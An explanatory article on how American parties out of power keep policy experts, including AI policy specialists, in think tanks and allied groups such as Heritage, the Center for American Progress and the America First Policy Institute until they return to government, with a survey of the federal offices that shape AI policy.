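# How parties out of power keep AI policy experts in think tanks until they return to government

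## Why does a party that leaves the White House need somewhere to keep its policy people?

In American politics, a party's policy bench consists of the people it could appoint to policy posts when it next wins the presidency, and the organisations that employ them in the meantime, mostly think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and companies. The bench exists because each president appoints people to the upper levels of government, and nearly all of them lose their jobs when the other party wins. Artificial intelligence is a recent addition to the subjects a bench has to cover, and it is difficult to cover because few people know the field well and many of them could earn more elsewhere.

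### Who leaves when the presidency changes hands

A president's administration chooses political appointees, who normally leave when the other party takes over, while career civil servants get their jobs through a competitive process and stay. A new president has more than 4,000 appointed positions to fill, and more than 1,300 of them need a Senate vote, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026). Counts vary a little with the date and the method. In *Presidential Transitions* (2024), Henry Hogue of the Congressional Research Service put the number of appointees at about 3,700, within a federal leadership of more than 7,000.

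The posts come in four kinds. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, by the Partnership for Public Service, has the best recent figures for two of them, drawn from government personnel data up to January 2026. The Partnership is a non-profit that wants Congress to cap the number of appointees, so it has a stake in the subject. The website PolicyRisk gives a rough estimate for presidential appointments that don't require Senate confirmation.

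| Kind of post | Number | Senate vote | Typical jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential appointment with Senate confirmation | More than 1,300 | Yes | Cabinet secretaries, agency heads, assistant secretaries, ambassadors | Brookings |
| Presidential appointment without confirmation | About 400 | No | White House advisers, members of boards and commissions | PolicyRisk |
| Non-career Senior Executive Service | 770 | No | Senior managers just below the confirmed officials | Partnership for Public Service |
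| Schedule C | 1,835 | No | Chiefs of staff, policy advisers, communications directors | Partnership for Public Service |

Many of these jobs have little to do with making policy. About two thirds of the presidential appointments that need no Senate vote are seats on commissions, boards and similar bodies, and many Schedule C appointees handle the press or relations with Congress. So a party needs far fewer than 4,000 people for any one field, such as AI. But most of the policy advisers who do the daily work in that field hold jobs in the lower rows of the table, and the public rarely learns their names.

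Most appointees serve at the president's pleasure and step down when that president leaves office. Hogue notes some exceptions, such as Robert Gates, who became secretary of defense under George W. Bush in 2006 and stayed on under Barack Obama until 2011. Congress has also given some officials, mainly on regulatory boards, fixed terms or protection from removal, so they can stay after a president leaves.

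Most other advanced democracies have a few dozen to a few hundred political appointees, according to the Partnership's comparison. In Britain, the permanent secretary who runs a ministry stays through a change of government, and ministers who lose office usually keep their seats in Parliament. American cabinet members may not sit in Congress, so people in a defeated administration have to find other employers.

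Career officials are supposed to provide continuity between administrations, but there are now fewer senior ones. The Partnership counted 8,127 career members of the Senior Executive Service at the end of the Biden administration and 5,837 in January 2026. If the losses persist, the next president's appointees will have fewer experienced managers to rely on and will have to bring more of the knowledge themselves.

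### The weeks before inauguration

The transition is the period of about eleven weeks between a presidential election and the inauguration, when the winner chooses people and first actions. Under the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, the government supports candidates' teams even before the vote. Congress set aside $10.4 million for that pre-election work in fiscal 2024, according to the Partnership's Center for Presidential Transition. Private donors cover much of the rest.

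Two jobs take up most of the transition. Agency review teams go into the departments to learn what decisions are pending, but only after the incoming team signs an agreement with the outgoing White House. Donald Trump's team signed on 26 November 2024, three weeks after the election. Meanwhile, a personnel team sorts candidates. Joe Biden's personnel team had around 250 staff and 200 volunteers in 2020, while Trump's had about 100 staff and volunteers in 2016, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Personnel Opportunities and Challenges for Trump's Second Term* (2025).

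Even a large team cannot do all of this without preparation. Biden in 2021 and Trump in 2025 each made slightly more than 1,100 appointments to Schedule C and non-career executive posts by the end of March, and both were fast by historical standards. To fill posts that quickly, a team needs a list of candidates, and some idea of what each can do, well before election day. Somebody has to compile that list while the party is out of office, and federal transition money does not pay for four years of that work.

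### Where the people wait

A think tank is an organisation, usually non-profit, that produces policy research and advice for government and the public. Many in Washington also take in officials from the last administration, who often return to government when their party does. Voice of America's *Research 'Think Tanks' Have Back-and-Forth Relationship with Government* described this pattern early in Obama's presidency. The extent of this movement varies between think tanks. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, told the broadcaster that it had lost perhaps half a dozen of its nearly 900 researchers to the new administration. An advocacy group differs from a think tank mainly in its purpose, which is to press for particular policies by lobbying lawmakers or mobilising the public. Its research serves that end. Many organisations do both kinds of work.

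Under American tax law, a 501(c)(3) non-profit may not campaign for or against any candidate. It may publish research, brief candidates of all parties, run neutral voter education and do limited lobbying, and its donors can deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and it may support candidates as long as electoral politics is not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction.

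Under these rules, a 501(c)(3) may write a complete programme for the next administration and keep a list of people who could carry it out, as long as it stays out of election campaigns. Organisations that also want to do campaign work set up a separate, affiliated group. The conservative Heritage Foundation is a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) affiliate called Heritage Action for America, and the Center for American Progress, on the Democratic side, has its own Action Fund.

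### The offices where AI policy is made

Four federal offices matter most for AI policy, and political appointees lead all of them, although the president's freedom to choose varies.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and drafts national strategy on AI. The Senate must confirm its director. Many of its other staff are appointees or experts on loan from elsewhere, so the office can lose much of its knowledge in the January when a new president takes office. Its work depends on what the president asks for. In September 2026, for example, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

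The National Security Council coordinates the departments on foreign and military questions, and AI is now part of both. The president picks the national security adviser without Senate confirmation. Much of the staff comes on loan from other departments, which gives the council some continuity, but a president can send those people back too. In the spring of 2025, Trump removed a number of council officials and gave the adviser's job to Marco Rubio, who was already secretary of state.

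The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, including the rules on which advanced chips may go to China. An under secretary runs it with the help of assistant secretaries, all of whom the Senate must confirm. Career staff review licence applications and investigate violations.

The department's AI testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose director needs Senate confirmation. NIST (2026) announced in July that the Senate had confirmed Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The head of CAISI needs no Senate vote, but the post has been hard to keep filled. Collin Burns lasted less than a week, according to 24matins'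 *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Raman would stand in. This left the main federal office for testing AI models without a permanent head that summer. Fall gave no public reason for leaving, so his resignation is poor evidence that qualified people are scarce.

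A president can also shift the centre of AI policy by announcement. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined it. A party that plans its return around the current structure may find AI policy organised differently when it takes office.

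### What an AI specialist knows that a good generalist does not

AI risk expertise means knowledge of how advanced AI could cause severe harm and of the policies meant to prevent it. It includes model testing, which a government might use to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. This testing requires people who understand the models to work with people who understand pathogens or networks, and a model may seem safe only because the testers prompted it badly. The expertise also covers security, because developers have to stop thieves and foreign intelligence services from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

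Chip export controls show why general policy experience is not enough. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and the speed of passing data to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as a restricted chip but a data link just slow enough to escape the rule. A year later the department rewrote the rule to remove the link speed test. An official with a background in trade law could have drafted the first version well without anticipating a chip like the A800.

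An administration that lacks AI policy specialists will struggle to hire them quickly. AI companies want the same people and pay several times a federal salary. Candidates from those companies often own shares in them, and conflict-of-interest law bars officials from matters that affect their own holdings, so they must sell the shares or recuse themselves. Security clearances can take months. General policy staff can learn the subject, as most of today's specialists did, but they would be learning it in office, with decisions already due.

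A fair objection to keeping specialists ready is that appointees mostly set direction, and a capable generalist with strong career staff at CAISI or the export control bureau might do better than a specialist who has never run anything. That seems right where the career staff is strong, so the case for specialists depends partly on how many career experts remain. The government-wide figures for senior managers are not encouraging, though they do not show what has happened in these offices.

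### Two parties out of office

Both parties have recently needed somewhere to keep their policy people. Republicans were out of the White House from January 2021 to January 2025. According to Brookings researchers, three outside groups devoted ample resources during those years to preparing for a second Trump administration: the America First Policy Institute, the Center for Renewing America, and the Heritage Foundation through its Project 2025. Democrats have been out since January 2025. Because Republicans have already returned, their preparation can be compared with what they did in office, which isn't yet possible for the Democrats.

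The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but they remain out of the White House. When the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, 2026), and at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026).

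From then on Democrats can block Trump's nominees on their own. Everett (2026) reported before the vote, in *Democratic-controlled Senate would confirm ‘very few’ Trump nominees*, that few would get through. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson after the vote that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" nominees over the next two years. If so, acting officials would probably fill vacancies at the top of NIST or the export control bureau. Democratic committee chairs can also issue subpoenas and hold hearings on AI.

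Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 senators to reach a final vote and overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen saw an opening for AI regulation but recalled that the last one had closed after about six months. The new majorities give Democratic policy experts outside government some jobs on committee staffs and a more attentive audience in Congress, but Trump will fill the appointed posts in the executive branch until January 2029.

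## How does a think tank keep a party's officials ready to return?

A think tank keeps former officials ready by employing them and giving them time to plan, while they stay in touch with Congress and likely candidates. It also trains younger people for junior posts, and its leaders pass names to the transition team when their party wins. The Heritage Foundation did all of this for Ronald Reagan in 1980 and 1981, and Democrats later built organisations that worked much the same way. But most older think tanks had a different purpose, and some still do little of this.

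### Which think tanks take this on

Weaver's *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989) sorted American think tanks into three models that scholars still use. A "university without students" hires academics, who largely choose their own subjects and write books and journal articles. A contract researcher works mainly for government agencies, which set the questions and receive the reports. An advocacy tank argues for a set of political values, usually in short papers on current disputes, and hires more of its staff from government, parties and interest groups. The Brookings Institution's *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) classes Heritage and the Center for American Progress (CAP) as advocacy tanks.

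Former officials can wait in any kind of think tank. Jimmy Carter took many of his appointees from Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, neither of which is an advocacy think tank. Contract research organizations have the least reason to take in a party's former officials, because their clients are agencies that both parties run in turn. RAND, for example, took on only a handful of people from George W. Bush's outgoing administration, its spokesman told VOA.

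Advocacy think tanks have the most reason to keep a party's officials ready to return, and they have multiplied. In a student paper that traced every think tank in Washington from 1910 to 2010, Gilroy found that ideological ones came to outnumber the academic and contract kinds. A think tank closely tied to one party has less access to policymakers when the other party governs. But it also has its best people then, because a friendly administration would hire them away.

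### A salary and a title

In early 2001 Ken Baer, a former speechwriter for Al Gore, complained in the magazine *Slate* that Democrats had no "farm system" for the policy experts then leaving the Clinton administration, himself included. Troy (2012) retells his argument in *Devaluing the Think Tank*. Republicans had plenty of places in Washington for their experts to work. The American Enterprise Institute, an older conservative think tank, had more researchers than three of the main Democratic-leaning ones combined. Democrats had traditionally gone back to universities, but Baer thought academic research had become too specialised to keep anyone close to policy. He expected that those who found no place would take corporate jobs and the party would lose them.

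John Podesta, Bill Clinton's last chief of staff, founded CAP in 2003 to fill that gap, with money from a few rich donors including George Soros and Herb Sandler. The Nation's *An Idea Factory for the Democrats* reported a staff of 35, several of them former Clinton officials, and a budget of $10 million for 2004. According to a private fundraising prospectus quoted in the article, the need for such a place had been "less obvious" under Clinton, when the White House had its own resources for developing policy. CAP was meant to replace those resources from outside government.

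A think tank gives former officials a title as well as an income. A title such as senior fellow gives journalists a reason to quote them. Without a post, they soon drop off the lists that journalists and committee staff keep. The nine communications staff at the Center for American Progress (CAP) got its people more than 200 television and radio appearances in about six months.

David Hayes was deputy interior secretary under Clinton. During the Bush years he worked for a large law firm, taught at Stanford and held a fellowship on energy at the Progressive Policy Institute, according to his biography in the *Obama-Biden Transition Project*. He then joined Obama's transition, became deputy interior secretary again, and went to CAP as a senior fellow in 2014. For someone with a law practice, a fellowship is probably worth more as a title than as a salary, but a younger policy adviser usually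 needs the salary.

Lost elections tend to produce new think tanks, partly, according to Troy, because established institutions have few vacancies and former senior officials often want to run something of their own. After Clinton's victory in 1992, for example, Republicans from the Bush administration set up two, Empower America and the Project for the Republican Future. The second closed in 1995, when its founder left to start a magazine.

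### Time to write plans

In *Onward!*, Edwin Feulner traces Heritage's plan for Reagan to a trustees' meeting in the autumn of 1979, when he was the foundation's president. Several trustees who had served in earlier Republican administrations recalled arriving in office with no practical plan for their departments and getting their first briefings from career civil servants or holdovers from the previous administration.

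Heritage's answer was *Mandate for Leadership*, which filled 20 volumes and 3,000 pages and made about 2,000 recommendations. White (1981), in *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation*, reported that it took 250 contributors and $100,000. Ronald Docksai, an aide to Senator Orrin Hatch, led the work on education. In the summer of 1980 he began meeting with ten colleagues from Capitol Hill, most of them also aides to Republican members. Many contributors were volunteers who drew salaries elsewhere, which helps explain the low cost. Feulner told White that Heritage would have had to absorb the cost if Reagan had lost.

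After the election, Heritage gave the transition team a draft, and Reagan handed out copies at his first cabinet meeting, according to the historian Kim Phillips-Fein in *The Mandate for Leadership, Then and Now* (2024). The book went through the government department by department, so a new appointee could turn straight to the relevant chapter. The plan already existed in November, when the transition team had no time to write one. Heritage has since published tallies of how much of it Reagan adopted.

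The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) did similar work on a smaller scale, typically with fewer than ten scholars. Moderate Democrats founded it in 1989, after the party had lost three presidential elections in a row. It was the research arm of the Democratic Leadership Council, which Clinton later chaired. PPI published a 388-page book, *Mandate for Change*, and Pitsch (1993) reported on the eve of Clinton's inauguration that many saw it as a virtual blueprint for his domestic policy. PPI's ideas included the national service programme AmeriCorps and work incentives for people on welfare.

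Troy distinguishes Heritage, which was filling in the details of a conservatism that most Republicans already held, from PPI, which wanted to move its party towards the centre. A think tank's experts may therefore belong to one wing of a party, and their plans may go unused if another wing wins the nomination.

CAP tried to avoid that by hiring from both wings. In September 2005 it published a plan to withdraw most American troops from Iraq over 16 months, when many Democrats in Congress, including Obama, still warned against leaving in haste. Crowley observed in *The Shadow President* that Obama's position was essentially the same by 2008. The war had become much less popular by then, and Obama might have reached that position without CAP, but he would have needed someone else to work out the details. Crowley also credits CAP with the health care proposal on which Obama, Hillary Clinton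 and John Edwards modelled theirs.

### Contact with Congress and candidates

A good study can arrive too late to influence a vote. In 1971 AEI sent congressional offices an analysis of a proposed supersonic aircraft a few days after the Senate had voted on its funding. Paul Weyrich, a Senate aide, called to ask why, and AEI's president replied that the institute hadn't wanted to affect the outcome. Two years later Weyrich and Feulner, another congressional aide, started Heritage and put it a few blocks from the Capitol. In June 1981 Heritage's analysis of block grants reached Congress the week before the committees met to decide on them.

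This work keeps former officials' knowledge current because they have to follow what Congress is doing from week to week. They also get to know aides who may later work in the same administration.

Candidates usually seek advice early. In *An Uphill Battle* (2020), Donald Abelson describes how in April 1998 George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, spent nearly four hours with scholars at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford. About a dozen of them became advisers to his campaign. The practice had grown by July 2008, when, Abelson writes, Obama had some 300 foreign policy advisers in 20 teams, many of them from think tanks. Each morning his aides sent him a briefing on world news and a list of questions he might face, with suggested answers.

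Primaries are awkward for a think tank tied to a party. Podesta was close to Hillary Clinton, but he kept CAP neutral and did not discourage staff who preferred Obama. Denis McDonough took leave from CAP to work on Obama's campaign, and Melody Barnes, who led the policy team, left to join it after the primaries. CAP therefore had people on the winning campaign even though its founder's candidate had lost.

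Abelson and a colleague, Carberry, argued in 1997 that how much a president relies on think tanks depends on his experience in Washington and the strength of his convictions. Outsiders with strong convictions, like Reagan, relied on them most, and insiders with weaker ones, like George H. W. Bush, relied on them least. The idea is plausible, since a governor who has never worked in Washington needs people who have. It fits Obama less well, because he was a sitting senator when he assembled his 300 advisers, and it failed badly with Donald Trump.

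### Training and vetting

Most appointees hold posts well below the cabinet. The American Prospect (2008) argued that under-secretaries and their deputies deserved more attention than they got, because they run much of the government and move up around the third year. A party that supports only its best-known people will be short of candidates for these jobs.

In 1981, Heritage trained 250 new congressional staff members in research, dealing with the press and tracking legislation. CAP mostly trained people by employing them. Brian Deese worked there as an economic policy analyst for several years while Bush was president, later became deputy director of the White House budget office, and in 2015 became a senior adviser to Obama. Christy Goldfuss ran CAP's public lands project for two years before moving to the National Park Service, and by 2015 she was acting head of the White House environmental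 council. *Think tank new 'training ground' for Obama's green team* (Bravender, 2015) lists many such careers. These careers show that CAP's staff got jobs and promotions, but not how much CAP taught them, since it presumably hired able people.

The government's formal vetting of appointees includes background checks and financial disclosure. A think tank screens candidates earlier and less formally. Its leaders have watched people work for years, so they know who writes clearly, who meets deadlines and whose politics fit. Heritage sent Reagan's team the résumés of many candidates, including several whose chapters in *Mandate for Leadership* served as samples of their work. Feulner has always stressed political fit, and insists that appointees must share the president's views before they arrive.

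The weakness is that people recommend those they know. Crowley reported that in late 2008, Democrats without connections were scrambling to reach Podesta. Paul Bledsoe, a former Clinton aide, told Bravender it was natural for Podesta to turn to people he had worked with. An expert who had spent the Bush years in a laboratory or a company and had no friends at CAP would have needed another route into the administration.

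### From the transition team into office

Fourteen Heritage staff members served on Reagan's transition teams, and one of its vice presidents worked temporarily in the White House personnel office to help find candidates. Education Week (1981) reported that Charles Heatherly, who had edited *Mandate for Leadership*, became executive secretary to the secretary of education. According to Phillips-Fein, the most prominent contributor to win a post was James Watt, the interior secretary.

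Reagan's administration drew 150 people from Heritage, Hoover and AEI combined over its two terms, according to Richard Haass's *Think Tanks and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2002). Reagan made thousands of appointments in those eight years, so most of his officials came from elsewhere.

Clinton drew on even fewer people, but they were close to him. Bruce Reed became policy director of the Democratic Leadership Council in 1990 and moved to Clinton's campaign in 1992 as deputy manager for policy, according to the Miller Center's *Bruce Reed Oral History* (2004). He then worked on domestic policy in the White House, as did William Galston, another of the group's thinkers. Having two people there gave the group a lot of influence for an organisation with fewer than ten scholars.

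Podesta's role in 2008 was the most direct of the three. Within 72 hours of Obama's victory speech, the campaign announced that he would co-chair the transition with Valerie Jarrett and Pete Rouse. Time's *Why The Center for American Progress Rules* said that Obama had in effect "contracted out" the formation of his government to Podesta. The transition's general counsel, Cassandra Butts, had been a senior vice president at CAP until that summer, and its operations director and co-director had also come from CAP.

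By Troy's account, about a third of CAP's staff joined the administration. Crowley put the staff at about 100 and CAP claimed 180, so a third would be between 33 and 60 people. That is a large loss for a think tank but a small part of the more than a thousand appointees a president needs in the first months. CAP recovered quickly, and by 2013 it had around 270 full-time staff and fellows. Some of those who left had also started to come back. Pete Ogden, CAP's former chief of staff, left in 2009 for posts in the State Department and the White House and returned four years later.

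The comparable organisation in defence and foreign policy was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007 with Podesta's help. During the transition, *The Wall Street Journal* called it a "top farm team" for the new administration. Flournoy became under secretary of defense for policy, and Campbell became an assistant secretary of state. Abelson also counts Susan Rice, Wendy Sherman and James Steinberg as CNAS people, but they sat on its board of advisers, Rice's main post was at Brookings, and none of the three went to the Pentagon.

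So CNAS did help people into office, including the Pentagon's top policy job, but it's harder to credit it with the earlier steps. It was less than two years old, and both founders had already held government posts and worked at another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. CNAS gave experienced people a place to gather shortly before an election, whereas CAP had employed some of its recruits for most of the Bush presidency.

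### Does the role damage the research?

Troy thinks a think tank that acts as a government-in-waiting comes under pressure to defend its party and attack the other one, and that its original research suffers. Donors want visible results and television producers want firm opinions. In 2008 the Center for American Progress spent about 40 per cent of its resources on communications and outreach, and employed about as many full-time bloggers as the Progressive Policy Institute had scholars. Troy has benefited from the arrangement he criticises, since he was deputy secretary of health and human services under George W. Bush and then joined the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

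Troy also found that 53 per cent of scholars at think tanks founded before 1960 held a PhD, compared with 23 per cent at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13 per cent at later ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks. One would expect newer think tanks to hire differently if they do a different job, and Troy grants that good policy work doesn't require a doctorate.

His point about silence is more worrying. CAP often attacked the Afghanistan war under Bush, but when Obama continued much the same policy, its Wonk Room blog ran no story on it for five months. Lee Edwards, a historian at Heritage, had predicted something like this in 2008, telling Crowley that the temptation for a think tank close to a president "is always to go along". One blog is a small sample, and as Troy says, self-censorship is almost impossible to measure. But experts who hope for a job have an obvious reason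 to stay quiet, both while their party is governing and while they wait for it to return.

Troy worries more that officials will stop believing any think tank. He quotes Karlyn Bowman of AEI, who wondered whether think tanks' currency was becoming like paper money in Weimar Germany.

Defenders mostly address a different question, which is whether the arrangement is useful. Haass, who was running policy planning at the State Department when he wrote, had moved between government and think tanks for 25 years. He argues that think tanks make up for the turnover at each transition, and that people who have worked in both do each job better. Hayes, who was at CAP when speaking, said the party benefited greatly from having a place to test ideas, train newcomers and use veterans' experience.

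Edwards (2001) writes in *Think Tanks and Presidents* that this practice is not new. John F. Kennedy's transition team used offices at Brookings and worked with about 100 scholars on its projects. Troy partly agrees, saying that early think tanks looked objective only because most of Washington shared their assumptions.

Both sides can be right, because a think tank may be good at keeping people ready and poor at research. This becomes a problem when an administration relies on it for both. Scott Segal, an energy industry lobbyist, told Bravender that the Obama administration had created an echo chamber by relying so heavily on CAP. His clients had reasons to dislike CAP's policies, but the risk he described is real. When the people who wrote a plan also choose the officials who will carry it out, few of those officials will be inclined to find fault with it. That matters most in technical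 fields, where outsiders may struggle to spot a mistake in the plan.

### The exception of 2017

Trump filled many of his first senior posts with business executives and retired generals. By Abelson's theory, he should have depended heavily on think tanks, because he had never held public office and had campaigned against Washington. A few days before the inauguration, Rogin (2017) reported in *Trump could cause 'the death of think tanks as we know them'* that the next round of nominees would also come largely from business. The headline quotes a transition official, who said that the people around Trump saw think tanks as for sale to the highest bidder.

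Past opposition to Trump was also a factor, as many AEI scholars had signed letters against him during the primaries. Even at Heritage, which had many people on the transition team, few had yet joined the administration.

The forecast held only for the first months. Abelson found that movement between think tanks and the administration had almost stopped at the start, and he concluded that his model had not allowed for a president who didn't want expert advice. But the think tanks survived by working more with Congress, the press and the civil service. Some did well under Trump, particularly the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had pressed him to leave the Paris climate agreement. Heritage later counted about 70 of its former employees in the transition or the administration, some of whom may have served only in the transition.

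Rogin had said John Bolton of AEI was unlikely to become deputy secretary of state. Bolton didn't get that job, but Trump made him national security adviser in April 2018. After Trump lost in 2020, several of his former officials set up their own think tanks.

### Biden's recruits in 2021

Joe Biden returned to the older pattern. His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had run the Penn Biden Center, a foreign policy institute that the University of Pennsylvania created around Biden after his vice presidency. Stilson, of the conservative Capital Research Center, quotes the liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, which called the institute "another holding pen" for future Biden officials. Stilson's employer investigates left-leaning non-profits, but he describes the practice as bipartisan.

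William Burns left the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to direct the CIA, and Ely Ratner went from CNAS to the Pentagon. Companies had also employed people between government jobs. Deese, the former CAP analyst, returned from the investment firm BlackRock to lead the National Economic Council. On AI, Biden's White House hired Jason Matheny, who had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology two years earlier.

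## How did Republican-aligned groups prepare people and plans between 2021 and 2024?

Donald Trump's first term began in disorder, and some of the officials who left with him in January 2021 set out to prevent a repeat in a second term. Three organisations did most of this work. Former officials founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) and the Center for Renewing America in 2021, and the Heritage Foundation led Project 2025, a coalition of conservative groups.

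The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) employed the most former senior officials and stayed closest to Trump. The Heritage Foundation wrote the most detailed public plan. The Center for Renewing America, which was much smaller, concentrated on how a president could control the federal bureaucracy. Nobody assigned the groups these separate tasks, and AFPI and Heritage became rivals.

### The America First Policy Institute

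Brooke Rollins, the former head of Trump's Domestic Policy Council, founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) with Larry Kudlow, a former Trump economic adviser, and Linda McMahon, the former head of the Small Business Administration. It opened in April 2021 with 40 staff and a first-year budget of $20 million, according to The Hill's *Trump alumni launch America First Policy Institute*. Rollins expected to double the budget to $40 million by 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, but tax records show revenue of almost $15 million in 2021 and $23 million in 2022, as Waldman and Bravender (2024) reported in *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world*. Revenue did not pass $40 million until 2024, when it reached about $51 million.

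By August 2024 AFPI had a team of nearly 200. A spokesperson told Waldman and Bravender that this included nine former Cabinet members, 20 former senior White House staff and nearly 50 other senior officials. Rollins reported more than $1 million from AFPI for 2024, and former Florida attorney general Pam Bondi reported $520,000. According to ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025), AFPI had paid nearly $2.6 million in recent years to people about to join the administration, and many incoming officials had yet to disclose their income.

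The main publication of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the *America First Agenda*, a policy book of about 250 pages. AFPI released a draft in April 2022 and the final version that July, when Trump spoke at its policy summit on his first trip back to Washington since leaving office. The book contained 196 recommendations for federal policy, according to AFPI's *Trump Administration Enacts or Advances Over 86% of America First Agenda* (2025). AFPI's first work on technology policy, a 2021 lawsuit against Meta, YouTube and Twitter, concerned online speech rather than AI.

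The preparation for taking office was less public. In October 2023 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) published an introduction to its Transition Project by Michael Rigas, who had served in the first Trump administration. Rigas interviewed possible appointees and drafted executive orders, according to *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, a study by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, which strongly opposes AFPI and its allies. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so on the first day in office a new president can sign one that others drafted months earlier.

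The America First Policy Institute's *2024 Impact Report* lists among the project's results for the year political appointee training for 469 people, 161 finished executive actions, and 183 action plans and personnel projects. More than 900 former officials had helped prepare plans since 2023. If that number is right, AFPI consulted over three times as many people as Heritage did for *Mandate for Leadership* in 1980, though the contributions may not be comparable, since attending a meeting takes less work than writing a chapter.

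AFPI's figures for its draft orders are hard to reconcile. In April 2024 Rollins told a women's event that 298 were "drafted and ready". In August AFPI claimed on its website that it had begun more than 50 and had another 100 in development. The total at the end of the year was 161. Rollins may have counted rough outlines. AFPI tried to keep the details of its planning private, so outsiders can't check how many orders were fit to sign.

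Because AFPI is a 501(c)(3), its sister organisation, America First Works, did the election campaigning. It sent 3,500 canvassers into eight states and claimed to have knocked on 5.7 million doors. A single impact report described both organisations' work to AFPI's donors and credited America First Works with supporting Trump's victory.

### The Center for Renewing America

Russell Vought directed the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and reviews most federal regulations, until Trump left office. Within a week, he had started a think tank with two of his aides, Ashlea Frazier and Rachel Semmel, according to Law Street Media's *Mastermind of the Federal Spending Freeze*. He had earlier been a vice president of Heritage Action, Heritage's political affiliate, according to News From The States.

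The organisation was first called the Center for American Restoration, according to Accountable.US (2024), a watchdog group critical of Vought. It still files its taxes under that name. Its 2024 filing, in ProPublica's *Center For American Restoration Inc*, shows revenue of $6.8 million, roughly an eighth of AFPI's, and expenses of $5.7 million. Vought earned $542,204 in salary and bonuses, according to E&E News' *Vought discloses finances, ethics deal*.

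Shortly before Trump's first term ended, Vought helped bring about an executive order creating Schedule F, a new category of federal job that would have made thousands of career officials easy to dismiss. He ran out of time to apply it, and Joe Biden rescinded the order. Trump tried to revive the policy by executive order in his second term, and opponents sued, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Man Behind the Trump Deregulatory Throne*.

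James Sherk, who had designed Schedule F in the White House, spent part of the Biden years at AFPI, so both organisations were paying someone who knew firsthand why the first attempt had failed. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping former officials together, because a newcomer could have copied the text of the old order but would have known less about what had delayed it.

The Center for Renewing America also worked on proposals that alarmed its critics. Accountable.US objected to plans to stop protests by invoking the Insurrection Act on the first day of the next conservative administration. The act lets a president use troops inside the country.

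Vought's largest contribution was to Heritage's Project 2025. He chaired its transition part and helped draft some 350 executive orders, regulations and other plans, ProPublica reported. His own organisation could have a large effect with a small staff because he worked through a much bigger coalition.

### Project 2025

More than 100 conservative groups joined Heritage in Project 2025. It had four parts: a policy book, a database of people who wanted jobs in the next administration, training courses for them, and a plan for the first 180 days. Heritage had done most of this for Ronald Reagan, but with its own staff and a circle of volunteers in Washington.

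Groups could belong to the coalition without doing much work. Wikipedia's *List of contributors to Project 2025* identifies several advisory board members, such as Concerned Women for America, that supplied no contributor to the book. A long list of partners still helped because it suggested that the whole conservative movement had agreed on a programme before there was a president to carry it out.

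Heritage's book revived the title *Mandate for Leadership* and ran to about 920 pages. It covered nearly every part of the government and was much more detailed than AFPI's plan. Waldman and Bravender found that the two had similar priorities on energy and climate, but *Mandate for Leadership* described how to break up and shrink the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, while AFPI's plan was far more general.

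Vought was drafting the secret plan for the first 180 days to speed up the work and avoid another chaotic start, according to ABC News' *Takeaways*. AFPI was drafting its own orders at the same time. Some of the work probably overlapped, because Vought's group and AFPI both wanted to make career officials easier to fire.

### How the plan became a liability

In 1980, Heritage gave Reagan's team a draft of its plan after the election, when his opponents could no longer campaign against it. Heritage published the new *Mandate for Leadership* in 2023, so Democrats had more than a year to search it for unpopular proposals. They read from it every night at their convention in August 2024.

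Trump had once described the work that became Project 2025 as a road map for "exactly what our movement will do". During the campaign he called the plans "ridiculous and abysmal" and denied knowing anything about them, according to Fortune (2024). His campaign staff celebrated when pressure forced out the project's director, Paul Dans. In August Trump named McMahon, who chaired AFPI's board, and Howard Lutnick, head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, to lead his transition team, the kind of role Heritage had spent two years competing for.

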